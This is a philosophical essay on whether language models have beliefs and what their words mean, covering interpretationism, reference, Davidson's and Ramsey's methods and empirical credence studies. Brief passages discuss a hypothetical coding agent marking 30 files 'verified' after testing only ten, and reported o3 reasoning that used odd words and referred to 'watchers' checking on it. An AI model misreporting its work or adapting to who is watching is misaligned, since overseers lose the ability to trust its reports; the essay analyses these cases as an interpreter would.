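Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, think people make the question much harder than it is. They start by observing that ChatGPT understands questions and answers them. They argue that anything that reliably gives correct answers on a topic knows things about it, and that anything that knows something believes it. Answering is also an action, actions involve intentions, and intentions involve goals. They conclude that ChatGPT has a mind much like ours. They treat each step as a reasonable inference that strong contrary evidence could overturn, and they point out that we learn about other people's minds without examining their brains.

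An interpreter can't take Cappelen and Dever's first observation for granted, though. To observe that ChatGPT answered a question about the capital of France, she must already have interpreted "Paris" as a word for Paris and the output as an answer. The imitation objection then applies to the step from correct answers to knowledge. Cappelen and Dever could reply that we might raise the same doubt about any human speaker. But the interpreter knows that ChatGPT, unlike Kurt, was trained to reproduce human text.

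They argue more convincingly that a model's errors don't show it has no beliefs. Children make things up, ignore questions and insist on claims they have no evidence for, and nobody concludes that children have no beliefs. A model's wrong guesses likewise show only that some of its sentences are poor evidence of what it believes.

Goldstein and Levinstein are more cautious. They think there is good evidence that language models represent the world, but on an interpretationist view a model also has to behave as though it pursues goals in light of its beliefs. They find some evidence of this in the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. After playing the responder, GPT-3 tended to make higher offers as the proposer. Coding agents provide better evidence, because they often write a plan, follow it for many steps and change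 it when it fails.

There are also reasons to doubt that a coding agent's outputs are good enough evidence for charity. The agent gets its goals from a user, it may forget everything when the session ends, and its training may have given it a patchwork of habits with no clear order of priority. The first two matter less for belief than for other questions about minds. An employee who is fixing a login page because her manager told her to still has beliefs about the code, and would have had them even if she forgot them overnight. The patchwork is a more serious problem, because an interpreter can't infer beliefs from actions without knowing what the actions are for.

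Goldstein and Levinstein think the most serious threat may be instability, because a small change in a prompt can lead to very different behaviour. They offer two replies. One is that each conversation produces a different agent with its own beliefs and desires, so we should not expect the agents to agree. The other is that a model has a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and gives different answers to different people to achieve it.

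The second reply raises a serious problem for anyone who relies on charity. If a model's answers vary because it tells people what they want to hear, it may have stable beliefs, but its answers are no longer a good guide to them. On the first reply, the answers are still evidence, but only about the conversation in which they occur.

### Does interpretationism attribute too much?

In *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, DeVita (2026) objects that interpretationism makes beliefs too easy to have. If having beliefs only requires that a coherent story about beliefs and desires fits the behaviour, then the chess computer Deep Blue knows how to play chess, and we could say that a robot vacuum cleaner wants to clean the flat. DeVita thinks such stories can account for behaviour while misdescribing what produces it. Words such as "believe" also suggest the psychology of living things,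 and may mislead people about what an AI system is.

Interpretationists can answer the objection about the vacuum cleaner. Frankish, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, attributes beliefs only when doing so yields predictions that we couldn't feasibly make from a system's design, and only in as much detail as those predictions require. If you know that a vacuum cleaner is built to cover the floor, attributing desires to it adds almost nothing to your predictions. But you can't predict that a chatbot will send Sally to Berdychiv just from knowing that it is built to converse. Chess computers also pass Frankish's test, and he accepts that they have beliefs about the game, so anyone who rejects that conclusion needs a stricter theory of belief.

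The worry about misleading words is easier to answer. Chalmers uses the term "quasi-beliefs", which leaves open whether the system has a real mind. DeVita finds explanations in these terms hollow and worries that they could miss states peculiar to AI. But an explanation that correctly predicts which file an agent will edit next is useful even if it doesn't describe other states, and researchers can look for those too.

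In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) take the opposite view to DeVita. They argue that methods for finding beliefs inside a model are too fragile, and that researchers should ground their interpretations in behaviour.

DeVita instead proposes the "cognitive graph", a diagram that traces a query through a system's stored information to its output. When the system gives a single true answer with certainty, it is in a "K-state", the counterpart of knowledge. A "B-state", the counterpart of belief, adds a degree of certainty between 0 and 1. A "D-state", the counterpart of desire, ranks the possible outputs by how well they serve a goal.

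These labels avoid the word "belief", but their criteria are not obviously stricter than those for belief. A program that looks up "sky" in a table and prints "blue" would seem to qualify for a K-state. We also have to know what the words mean before we can draw the graphs. DeVita's graph for the question "What color is the sky?" shows which possible answers the system rules out, so drawing it requires knowing that "sky" refers to the sky and "blue" to a colour.

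## Can the meanings of the words be settled first?

Davidson's interpreter had no dictionary for Kurt's language, but someone reading a chatbot's output usually knows the language it is in. So she could try giving every sentence its ordinary English meaning, which would leave only the model's beliefs to work out.

The shortcut would have helped with the four lamps. We had 256 interpretations when we didn't know what "glim" meant, which lamps the system took to be glim, or whether it was sincere. If we knew from a dictionary that "glim" means green, the word would have one possible extension instead of 16, and 16 interpretations would be left. If we also knew that the system was sincere, only one would be left, in which the system believes that lamps 1 and 2 are green and lamps 3 and 4 are not.

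The shortcut fails if a model's outputs have no English meaning, or if they have one but the model uses the words differently. Philosophers have mostly argued about whether the outputs have meanings, but an interpreter who wants to know what a model believes should worry more about how the model uses its words.

### Words with a history

In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) imagine a picnic where ants happen to leave a trail in the sand shaped like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Luke, who is taking a logic class, texts you the same sentence. The ants' trail isn't about anyone, but Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, since it was Gödel who proved that arithmetic is incomplete.

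Luke knows almost nothing about Peano. He has seen the name once, in a one-line article that made the same mistake, and his belief fits Gödel best. But when he uses the name, it refers to Peano, because he got it from people whose use of it goes back to Peano. This is an example of externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head.

Putnam makes the same point about "water" with his Twin Earth example. On this imaginary planet, the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but is a different chemical, XYZ. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on the two planets had matching beliefs about the liquid around them, but "water" referred to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth.

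Mandelkern and Linzen apply this to language models. A model that has never tasted an apple may still produce a word that refers to apples, because the text it learned from has a history that leads back to apples. That history would also count against the swapped interpretations on which "London" refers to Sydney. They think whether a model's words refer depends on whether the model belongs to a speech community, and they leave that question open.

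They do offer a suggestive comparison with an imagined person, Izzy, who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth. His only contact with the world is a screen that shows text and sends his replies. If he learned to write messages such as "Get me out of here!", most of us would accept that his words referred to things outside. The comparison shows that isolation doesn't prevent words from referring to the outside world. But we readily imagine Izzy wanting to get out, and the comparison doesn't establish that a model is enough like him for the same to be true of its words.

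In *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* (2025), Koch argues more firmly that models borrow the reference of names from the people who wrote their training text. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* objects that a model uses this text only as data on which words follow which, never as sentences about people, much as someone might count how often "and" occurs in a philosophy book. The paper argues instead that ChatGPT's names refer because its designers built it to produce true answers, just as a thermostat's display can be true although the thermostat intends nothing.

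The comparison with counting is unconvincing, because counting the word "and" would not let someone answer questions about Kant. The essay also relies partly on ChatGPT's account of how it works, which includes a disclaimer that it repeats published descriptions.

In *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), Cappelen and Dever propose that a name in a system's output refers to the main causal source of the information the system associates with it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that millions of people are called Muhammad. If most of the training text with that name is about the boxer Muhammad Ali, then when a model gives another Muhammad his credit score, the name would refer to Ali. This would follow if the model combined all its training text about people called Muhammad, but a model can use the surrounding words to tell these people apart, as a human reader does.

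### Meaning as a role in reasoning

The 2026 paper *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* accepts that training text connects a model's words to earlier human uses, but argues that externalism leaves something out. The missing part may be how words relate to one another. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued in 2022 that meaning consists in such relations, so a model's words can be meaningful even if the model has no contact with the things they name.

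The clearest example is "and". You can infer "It is raining and it is cold" from "It is raining" and "It is cold", and you can infer each of the shorter sentences from the longer one. On this view, anything that uses "and" according to these rules means *and* by it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye point out that a simple electrical circuit can have the same structure if its output is on only when both inputs are on. They conclude that the rules give "and" its meaning only if the sentences it joins already have meanings.

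Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, apply the approach to whole languages, following the philosopher Robert Brandom. Brandom explains meaning through the inferences that speakers accept in practice, such as "This is an apple, so it is a fruit". Speakers don't need the extra premise that all apples are fruits. Arai and Tsugawa think this account suits language models, which learn such inferences from examples of how people use words rather than from programmed rules of logic.

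In 1991, Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore raised a difficulty for this kind of theory. Suppose someone infers from "That is a brown cow" that the animal is dangerous. The inference could be part of what she means by "brown cow", or it could just reflect a belief she has about brown cows. Fodor and Lepore thought danger was obviously not part of the meaning. Arai and Tsugawa reply that a model learns "brown cows are dangerous" in the same way as "all bachelors are unmarried", from patterns in text. They add that Quine gave good reasons to doubt that anyone can separate truths about meaning from truths about the world.

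That may be a fair defence of the theory, but it doesn't help our interpreter, who wanted to settle the meanings first and then look for the beliefs. She can't do that if nothing separates the inferences that give a word its meaning from those that express an opinion.

### The argument that outputs are meaningless

Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject both approaches. Their argument has two premises:

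1. Words have a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if the speaker has suitable intentions.
2. Language models have no such intentions.

If both are true, the outputs of language models are meaningless.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye use the bat stuck in the window to support the first premise. Another of their examples is "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses." Either woman could be wearing the glasses, and they could belong to either. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think only the speaker's intention can settle which reading is correct. Even the meaning of "There is something in the boot" depends on whether the speaker is using British English, in which a car has a boot, or Canadian English, in which a boot is footwear.

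These intentions needn't be conscious. If Sita's concept of the flying animal leads her to say "bat", that is enough for her to mean the animal.

Stone and Stojnić reject the first premise because of slips of the tongue. Suppose a quiz contestant wants to say that cats belong to the family Felidae, but accidentally says "Rats belong to the family Felidae." She loses the point because what she said was false. Her sentence meant that rats belong to the family, even though she never intended to use the word "rats".

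Stone and Stojnić argue that what a speaker says depends on which word her language system selected, whether or not she intended that word. In the bat example, Sita's language system selected the word for the animal, so she said something false about an animal. Their view accounts for both this case and the contestant's mistake. The contestant's mistake is awkward for anyone who thinks a speaker's intentions determine what she says.

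Stone and Stojnić treat pronouns similarly. In "Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him", "him" refers to Phil if Liz was responding to the tickling, and to Stanley if the sentence is listing two similar events. People find it odd to say "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her". They hear "her" as a mistaken reference to Reagan, even though Thatcher is the only woman in the sentence. If pronouns just followed the speaker's likely intention, people would easily hear "her" as Thatcher. Stone and Stojnić conclude that rules of language fix the reference once we know how the clauses are connected. But when a chatbot produces an ambiguous sentence like the one about Phil, something about the chatbot still has to determine how the clauses are connected.

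Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the second premise by describing how models work. The software that cuts text into tokens gives "bat" the same number whether it means the animal or the sports equipment. The network receives only numbers, which could just as well represent proteins or the brain activity of a fish. When someone asks how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University, Sita remembers which train to take, while a model calculates which token is likely to come next.

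The point about "bat" holds only at the first step. Attention then adjusts each word's vector to its context, so "racket" gets one vector when it appears near "tennis" and another when it appears near "banging". Stone and Stojnić cite evidence that models distinguish word senses in this way. The contrast with Sita is also unfair, because it describes her in terms of memories and the model in terms of calculations, and a description of her neurons wouldn't mention trains either.

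Hattiangadi and Schoubye have a better argument, which they use against Lederman and Mahowald. They imagine a community that speaks English*, a language with the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If its members happened to write exactly the same texts as English speakers, a model trained on their texts would have the same weights as a model trained on English. So nothing inside the English-trained model can make its words mean what they mean in English.

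An externalist can accept this, because the example works the same way as Twin Earth. Two models with the same weights could mean different things by their words, just as two people with matching beliefs could use "water" for different liquids. The example refutes the view that the weights alone determine the meanings, but not the view that the history of the words does.

Suppose Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right anyway. They accept that people learn a lot from chatbots, and explain this by saying we give the outputs an "ersatz meaning" by pretending that a competent speaker produced them. They recommend choosing whichever meaning is likely to teach the reader most. That is sensible advice for someone who wants to learn about bats, but she can't then treat the meaning she chose as evidence of what the model believes.

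### A name nobody has used before

Lederman and Mahowald think a language model's new sentences can inherit their meaning from human writing, much as a photocopied page about Shakespeare still refers to Shakespeare. A program that picked single words at random from books would also produce words that refer, but any sentence they happened to form would mean nothing, because the arrangement would be accidental. A language model's arrangement of words depends on the text it was trained on, so a model trained on intelligible text produces intelligible text, and one trained on gibberish would produce gibberish.

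But inheritance can't explain a new name. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a real historical figure, invent a name for that person and give some facts. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety, and died on the scaffold during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, yet nobody had called him that before. They also describe a task in which a model draws a picture from keyboard characters and names its parts. No earlier writer could have referred to those parts, because they didn't exist until the model drew them.

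On a standard theory, a new name refers to something only if someone intends it to. Lederman and Mahowald consider four groups of people who might have this intention.

| Whose intention? | Objection |
|---|---|
| The people who rated the model's answers during training | A model without this training could probably do the task too. |
| The developers | Two teams could build the same model, one as a chatbot and one to measure how probable sentences are. It would be odd if only the chatbot's names referred. |
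| The person who wrote the prompt | A random process could produce the same prompt by chance, and the name would still seem to refer. |
| The readers | If a frog croaked only before wet nights, and its croak sounded like "rain", readers could learn about the weather from it. The croak still wouldn't be a word for rain. |

The remaining possibility is that the model itself introduces the name. If it has beliefs, desires and intentions, it can do this as a person does. Lederman and Mahowald therefore take new names to be some evidence that models have these attitudes, at least as interpretationists understand them. They admit that one could instead deny that the new names refer to anything.

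Stone and Stojnić think no intention is needed. Suppose a friend plays the same game and produces the same description, but is trying to describe Paul Barras, another politician of the Revolution, and gets the facts wrong. They say the text is still about Robespierre, because he is the person it describes.

This seems right about the text, since the description consists of old words that already refer to things, but it doesn't settle whom the friend had in mind. To find out, we could ask her whether Marion Starlight was still alive in 1800. Robespierre died in 1794 and Barras in 1829, so if she says yes, and goes on to say other things that fit only Barras, we would conclude that she was thinking of him. We could put the same questions to a model. If its later answers consistently fitted Barras, the text alone would not explain them, and we would have a reason to attribute a belief to the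 model. So the first passage about Marion Starlight is weaker evidence of attitudes than Lederman and Mahowald suggest, and the model's later use of the name could be stronger evidence.

### Does the model use the word that way?

Stone and Stojnić defend the view that a sentence keeps its ordinary public meaning whatever is going on in the speaker. If they are right, knowing what a sentence means is not enough to tell an interpreter what the speaker believes. The quiz contestant, for example, had a belief about cats but uttered a sentence about rats.

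We can usually ignore the possibility that a person's use of a word differs from the public one, because slips are rare and someone soon corrects a child who calls every animal a dog. We have to find out how often a model's use differs.

Suppose a coding agent has written "verified" next to 30 files. The log shows that it opened all 30 but ran the tests on only ten. Its manager understands "verified" to mean that the tests passed, as anyone in the company would. On that meaning, at least 20 of the entries are false, and the manager has a legitimate complaint whatever the agent meant. But there are several possible explanations for what the agent wrote. It may believe that it ran all the tests, it may know that it didn't and be hiding this, or it may use "verified" for any file it has opened.

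The manager could ask the agent to sort the files into "tests run" and "opened only". If it puts the 20 files under "opened only" and still calls them verified, it probably isn't mistaken about what it did, and it isn't making much effort to hide it. It seems to be using "verified" in its own way. But this test assumes that the agent uses "tests run" and "opened only" in the ordinary way. The manager can check any of these words, but each check relies on the meanings of other words.

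Odd usage is more likely in the reasoning a model writes before its answer than in the answer itself. People rate the answers, so training tends to keep their wording understandable. Training for reasoning mostly rewards the model for getting the right result, so the wording of the reasoning can drift. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, published examples from OpenAI's model o3. In its reasoning, o3 kept using words such as "disclaim", "overshadow" and "vantage" where their English meanings made little sense. It also mentioned "watchers", apparently meaning whoever might be checking on it.

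The word "disclaim" may have had a stable use of its own, or it may have been a verbal habit with no effect on the reasoning, so it would be rash to assume that it was part of a private code. An investigator could collect the passages where it appears and look for something they have in common. She could also delete or replace the word and let the model continue. If the rest of the reasoning and the answer stay the same, the word was probably filler. If they change in a regular way, the pattern is a clue to the word's function.

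A dictionary can't settle what a system's words mean, as Stone and Stojnić's theory implies. On their view, which word a system has produced depends on which item it selected internally and where that item came from, not on the spelling. They allow that a malfunctioning model might output something that looks like one word but is another, or is no word at all. So even to establish that o3's "disclaim" was the English verb, we would need to know something about the model's activations.

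Numbers raise the same problem, since a model that writes "90 percent sure" may not use the phrase for a credence of 0.9.

English meanings are still the best starting point for interpreting what a model tells its users. They are a hypothesis about how the model uses its words, and the interpreter should drop that hypothesis for any word whose English meaning stops matching what the model does. For a word like "disclaim" in a model's private reasoning, she may have to start as Quine's linguist did with "Gavagai", by noting what is happening each time the word appears.

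## Can a system's choices reveal its beliefs?

An interpreter who doubts that a model uses "90 percent sure" to mean a credence of 0.9 can look at the model's decisions instead, as with the cart's route in the fog. But a single choice rarely reveals a credence. A man who takes an umbrella may think rain is likely, or he may think it unlikely but hate getting wet. To infer either his credence in rain or his dislike of getting wet from that choice, the interpreter has to know the other.

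### Ramsey's wagers

The British philosopher Frank Ramsey solved this problem in his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability". He showed how to work out credences and utilities together from choices alone. Suppose Kurt prefers cake to apples, and we can offer him wagers he understands.

1. Find an event that Kurt thinks is as likely as not. Offer him cake if a coin lands heads and an apple if it lands tails, or the same wager with the prizes swapped. If he doesn't mind which wager he gets, his credence in heads is 0.5, because any other credence would make one of the wagers better.
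2. Use the coin to measure his desires. Give cake a utility of 100 and an apple a utility of 0. If Kurt would just as soon have a pear as toss the coin for cake or an apple, the pear is worth 50 to him. If he would just as soon have a bun as toss the coin for cake or a pear, the bun is worth 75.
3. Use the utilities to measure his other credences. Offer him cake if it rains tomorrow and an apple if it doesn't. If he would just as soon have the bun, his credence in rain is 0.75:

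P(rain) = (U(bun) − U(apple)) / (U(cake) − U(apple)) = 75 / 100

The method works only if Kurt doesn't care about the coin for its own sake. If he thinks heads brings bad luck, the first step goes wrong, and so does every later step. His preferences also have to fit together. If he prefers cake to a pear and a pear to an apple, but doesn't prefer cake to an apple, no set of utilities will describe him. Ramsey therefore had to assume that Kurt's preferences were consistent in this way, much as Davidson's interpreter assumes that his beliefs are consistent.

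Davidson had tried to run experiments of this kind. In Argumenta's *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson* (2017), Pol-Vincent Harnay and Pétronille Rème describe the work he did at Stanford in the 1950s with Patrick Suppes and a colleague named Siegel. For the chance event, they used a die marked with nonsense syllables. People still became attached to particular syllables, for instance when the same one came up three times in a row. They also became optimistic after a run of wins and pessimistic after a run of losses. So the experimenters used three dice, changed the die after every toss, and paid out later.

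Ramsey's method separates belief from desire, but only if the experimenter already knows what the subject understands the words to mean. The psychologist Ward Edwards had tested whether people chose differently when he described the same bet with the loss first instead of the gain. Davidson later drew a general lesson from this "wording effect". Experimenters have to describe complicated wagers in words, so he asked, "how can the experimenter know what those words mean to the subject?"

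### Preferences between sentences not yet understood

Davidson wanted a method for working out a speaker's beliefs, desires and meanings together. *Jedinstvena teorija mišljenja, značenja i djelovanja*, the Bosnian translation of his essay "A Unified Theory of Thought, Meaning, and Action", starts from a single attitude: preferring that one sentence be true rather than another. Kurt has planted barley, so he would rather "Es regnet" ("It's raining") were true than "Die Sonne scheint" ("The sun is shining"). An interpreter might discover this preference without knowing what either sentence means.

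She can't use Ramsey's wagers, because she would have to understand Kurt's language before she could tell that he took a sentence as offering a wager. Davidson turned instead to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, which doesn't require wagers. Jeffrey gives every proposition a desirability, which we can think of as how welcome it would be to learn that the proposition is true. If a proposition could be true in several ways, its desirability is the average of theirs, weighted by how likely each is.

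A tautology is true whatever happens, as "It is raining or it is not raining" is. Learning that it is true is no news at all, so Jeffrey sets its desirability at 0. But a tautology can be true in two ways, with A true or with A false. The weighted average of the two therefore has to be 0:

P(A) × des(A) + (1 − P(A)) × des(not-A) = 0

Rearranging this gives a credence in terms of desirabilities alone:

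P(A) = des(not-A) / (des(not-A) − des(A))

If A has a desirability of 3 and not-A has a desirability of −2, then P(A) = −2 / (−2 − 3) = 0.4. This makes sense if we think of desirability as how good or bad the news would be. If rain would be wonderful news for Kurt and no rain would be only slightly bad news, he must have been expecting it to stay dry.

Before the interpreter can use the formula, she has to know which of Kurt's words means "not", and Davidson found a way to identify it from preferences. Suppose a word "zot" joins two sentences and means "not both". Then "A zot A" means that A is false, and "B zot (B zot B)" is a tautology, since B and not-B can't both be true. Nobody can prefer both A and not-A to a tautology, because the tautology's value is an average of theirs. So if the speaker ranks "A zot A" above "B zot (B zot B)", he will not also rank A above "B zot (B zot B)". Davidson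 argued that if a joining word follows this pattern for all sentences, and the speaker isn't indifferent between all of them, it can only mean "not both". The interpreter can then use it to define "not", "and" and "or".

Once the interpreter has identified "not", she can apply the formula to every sentence, though she still doesn't know what any of them means. She then looks for what makes Kurt's credences change. If his credence in "Der Kaffee ist fertig" goes up whenever the coffee is ready, she has a first guess at the sentence's truth conditions. If he becomes more confident of one sentence whenever he becomes more confident of another, he may be treating the second as evidence for the first. A simple record of the sentences he accepts wouldn't show this connection, which helps her interpret words for things nobody can see directly.

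This example assumed the desirabilities of 3 and −2. In practice, the interpreter has only Kurt's preferences, which rank sentences. As Davidson acknowledged, that ranking doesn't always determine a unique set of numbers in Jeffrey's theory. Suppose all of Kurt's desirabilities are above −4. We can replace every desirability x with 7x / (4 + x), and multiply the credence that goes with it by (1 + x/4). This leaves Kurt's preferences unchanged, because the sentences stay in the same order. But A and not-A now have desirabilities of 3 and −7, and his credence in A is 0.7.

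Davidson was content with this, because he had expected the same kind of slack in interpretation, and he again compared it to measuring weight in grams or ounces. That comparison seems to understate the difference here, since someone with a credence of 0.4 in A and someone with a credence of 0.7 disagree about whether A is more likely true than false. To choose between these credences, the interpreter needs something besides preferences, such as the assumption that Kurt's credence in rain is roughly what his evidence supports.

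Davidson presented this as a conceptual exercise and did not suggest that anyone learns a language this way. It shows that meaning, belief and desire could be worked out together from one kind of evidence, provided that the speaker's preferences are consistent enough. Researchers studying language models have usually simplified the task by writing the choices in English.

### Bets that pay nothing

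The cart needed to recharge, so it had something to lose by going to the wrong lamp. A language model usually doesn't. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, argue that this rules out the standard ways of getting an honest credence from someone. If we offer a person a dollar if P is true or a dollar if Q is true, her choice shows which she thinks is more likely. We can also ask for a number x and pay her by a formula called the Brier score:

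- If the proposition is true, she gets 1 − (1 − x)² dollars.
- If it is false, she gets 1 − x² dollars.

Suppose her credence is 0.6. If she reports 0.6, she expects 0.6 × 0.84 + 0.4 × 0.64 = 0.76 dollars. If she exaggerates and reports 0.9, she expects 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.19 = 0.67 dollars. Whatever her credence is, she expects the most money when she reports it honestly. But a model can't receive the money, and it is unclear whether it would care about money if it could. Herrmann and Levinstein add that models don't plan ahead or act in the world. They conclude that we should look for beliefs inside the model, and they propose four standards for recognising one there.

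The point about planning is outdated, since coding agents now carry out plans over many steps. The point about payment still holds, but researchers have found that they don't need to pay the model. They can state the payoffs in a prompt and ask the model what it would recommend, just as a financial adviser can tell a client which bet to take without wanting the client's money. The researcher then sets the utilities, and only the credence has to come from the model.

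A model's choices between bets reveal its beliefs only if it understands the payoffs and tries to act on them. If it recommends against a good bet, it may think the event unlikely, have misread the terms, or be generally reluctant to recommend gambling. Herrmann and Levinstein's objection then narrows to the claim that a hypothetical bet tests both what the model believes and whether it follows instructions.

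A modern version of Ramsey's approach would not need to stipulate utilities. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews 2026) describes a test in which a model repeatedly divides a budget among assets, each of which pays out in only one state of the world. The economists Federico Echenique and Kota Saito proved exactly which patterns of purchases could come from a single set of credences and a single utility function of the usual shape. Andrews found no study that had run this test on a language model.

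### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder used stated payoffs in their study of kidney patients, werewolf games and social science experiments. For each kidney patient, their 16 requests were:

| Type of request | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Probability as a number | 1 | Estimate the probability that this patient has the disease |
| Choice from five ranges or phrases | 2 | "Very unlikely" to "very likely" |
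| Plain decision | 1 | Should this patient be screened? |
| Decision with a threshold | 4 | Screen if the probability is at least 20 percent |
| Bet | 4 | Gain 4 points if the patient has the disease, lose 1 if not |
| Decision with costs | 4 | Missing a case is 4 times as bad as a needless screening |

Anyone who only wants the best expected result should give the same answer to the last three examples. A bet that gains 4 or loses 1 is worth taking if the probability of winning is above 1 / (4 + 1), or 20 percent. The other versions used thresholds of 5, 10 and 33.3 percent.

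Smolin and Wilder assumed that each case has one hidden number z, between 0 and 1, that lies behind all 16 answers. For the yes-or-no requests, they related it to the answers using log-odds. The odds of an event with probability p are p / (1 − p), and the log-odds are the logarithm of that:

log-odds of answering yes = α + β × log-odds of z

Each request has its own α, which reflects how readily the model answers yes, and its own β, which reflects how sharply the answer depends on z. The model's fitted threshold for a request is the value of z at which yes and no are equally likely. β must be positive, so a higher z can only make yes more likely. Without a restriction like this, the result would mean little, because a sufficiently complicated formula could encode any behaviour in one number.

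The researchers estimated α and β from some of the cases. For new cases, they inferred the hidden number z from the answers to the three probability questions and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also did the reverse, using the decisions to predict the probability answers. The predictions accounted for roughly 60 to 90 percent of the variation in the strongest models' answers, and much less for weaker models. Neither a second hidden number nor a more flexible formula improved the predictions.

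Fitting a separate α and β for every request may make the task too easy. If a model says 60 percent but refuses a bet worth taking at anything above 33 percent, the formula can still fit the refusal by giving that bet a high threshold. Smolin and Wilder therefore ran a harder test, using one α and one β for all the thresholds, bets and costs, with the instructed threshold built into the formula. They fitted it on two types of request, or two fields, and predicted the third. The strongest models remained highly predictable, while the weaker ones became considerably less so. This is better evidence of belief than the main result because it resembles using a person's opinion about the weather to predict a decision we have never seen them make.

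The best models could also report their own hidden number quite well. Their answer to the one question that asked for a probability had over 90 percent of the predictive success of all their other answers combined. A weak model's stated probability was a much poorer guide.

Smolin and Wilder kept only the cases in which they could read all 16 answers. They kept nearly all cases for most models but only 63 percent of the werewolf cases for Llama 3.1 70B, so the results may make that model look more orderly than it is.

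It is also unclear which proposition the hidden number is a credence in. The patient profiles list age, weight, heart disease and smoking. If a model used "has chronic kidney disease" for anyone in generally poor health, one number would predict its answers just as well. To tell the two meanings apart, we would need patients who are ill but have healthy kidneys, and patients with kidney disease who otherwise seem fine. The same problem arose with "glim", where the green lamps were also the ones numbered below 3.

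### What does "60 percent" mean?

Smolin and Wilder set the scale of z by making a further assumption about meaning, that the probability a model states equals, on average, its hidden number. If the model says "60 percent", they take that as a noisy reading of a credence of 0.6. They need some such assumption because the yes-or-no answers alone don't fix the scale.

Suppose a model recommends screening whenever its credence in the disease is above 0.2. If we multiply the odds of every credence by 4, and the odds of the threshold too, the threshold becomes 0.5 and the model still recommends screening in exactly the same cases.

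| | Credence | Credence with the odds multiplied by 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Patient 1 (not screened) | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| Threshold for screening | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Patient 2 (screened) | 0.50 | 0.80 |

Multiplying the odds for every credence by the same factor adds the same amount to each one's log-odds. We can cancel this by lowering α in Smolin and Wilder's formula, which leaves the predicted decisions unchanged. In the first column, the model's credences are lower, and it cautiously screens people who are probably healthy by those credences. In the second, its credences are higher, and it screens only people who probably have the disease. We can't tell from the yes-or-no answers which description is right unless we also take the instructed thresholds at face value.

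So the interpreter has to assume what percentages mean in at least one context. She can assume that "60 percent" expresses a credence of 0.6 when the model reports a probability, or that "at least 20 percent" refers to a credence of 0.2 when the model follows an instruction. Smolin and Wilder made the first assumption and used it to check the second. They plotted the thresholds of three models, and the strongest, GPT-5.6 Terra, had fitted thresholds close to the instructed ones. Qwen3 32B was less accurate, and Gemma 3 4B was the least accurate. The weaker models also had different thresholds for equivalent requests and often needed a higher probability before they would take a bet.

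The agreement in the strongest model shows that the model uses percentages the same way when it reports and when it decides. But it doesn't show that the model uses them as we do. If the model used "20 percent" for a credence of 0.5 in both places, its reports and decisions would still agree.

The bets help with this because their terms are in points, not percentages. A model that switches at a credence of 0.5 when it stands to gain 4 points or lose 1 turns down many bets that favour it. It might do this because it dislikes losses four times as much as it likes gains. That seems unlikely for a model advising on imaginary points, but we can't rule it out without assuming something about what the model wants. We again have three unknowns, as we did when the lamp system might have been lying.

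A better way to fix the scale would be to ask about several possibilities that exclude one another, or several of which the model knows how many are true. In one of the werewolf games, a player who knows that she is innocent has six opponents left, and the rules say that two of them are werewolves. If she has no idea who they are, her credence should be 1/3 for each, for a total of 2. Multiplying the odds by 4 would raise each credence to 2/3, for a total of 4. On that interpretation, the model would expect four werewolves after reading that there are two. Smolin and Wilder asked about only one player per case, so they could not use this check. The check relies on charity, since it assumes that the model's credences are coherent and that it has understood the rules, but it doesn't require taking "60 percent" at face value.

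A model's next-token probabilities can't fix the scale either, because they are not credences. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *From Model Choice to Model Belief*, call the probability a model gives to each option when it chooses "model belief", such as 0.49 for one brand of nappies and 0.51 for another. They use these probabilities to predict what the model will pick, and they say that the name is only a convenient label.

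### When statements and choices come apart

Other researchers have found less agreement between what models say and what they do. In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (2025), Pal and colleagues found that models' stated confidence did not match their actions. In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (2026), Chen and colleagues found that models' stated probabilities broke the rules of probability. Smolin and Wilder cite both papers and reply that people are inconsistent in the same ways. It is hard for anyone to turn a vague belief into a number, so a few contradictions don't show that there is no belief behind the answers.

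That reply is reasonable, but it makes it hard to say how much inconsistency is too much. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) offer a sharper test that requires no assumption about the model's preferences. If a stated probability reflects all the model's information about whether a patient is ill, then its decision should give us no further information about whether that patient is ill.

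Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30 percent chance of having a disease, and 30 of them turn out to have it, exactly matching the estimate. The model also diagnosed the disease in 40 of the patients, and 24 of those 40 had it, compared with only 6 of the other 60. Its diagnoses separate the patients quite well, even though it gave them all the same probability. Yamin and colleagues write that agents like this must "know more than they say".

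One study tested two settings of GPT-5, along with DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout, on heart disease, diabetes, and the causes of fever and crying in children. The models could diagnose the condition, rule it out or decline to decide. In all 16 combinations of model and condition, the decision carried some information that the stated probability lacked, though usually not much. Knowing the decision reduced the error in predicting who was ill by about 5 or 6 percent on average for the two GPT-5 settings and DeepSeek R1, with wide margins of error, and by 15 percent for Llama.

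They also checked whether a higher stated probability moved a model towards the actions that make sense if the patient is ill. It clearly did in nine of the 16 combinations and clearly did not in one, Llama on fever. The other six were inconclusive.

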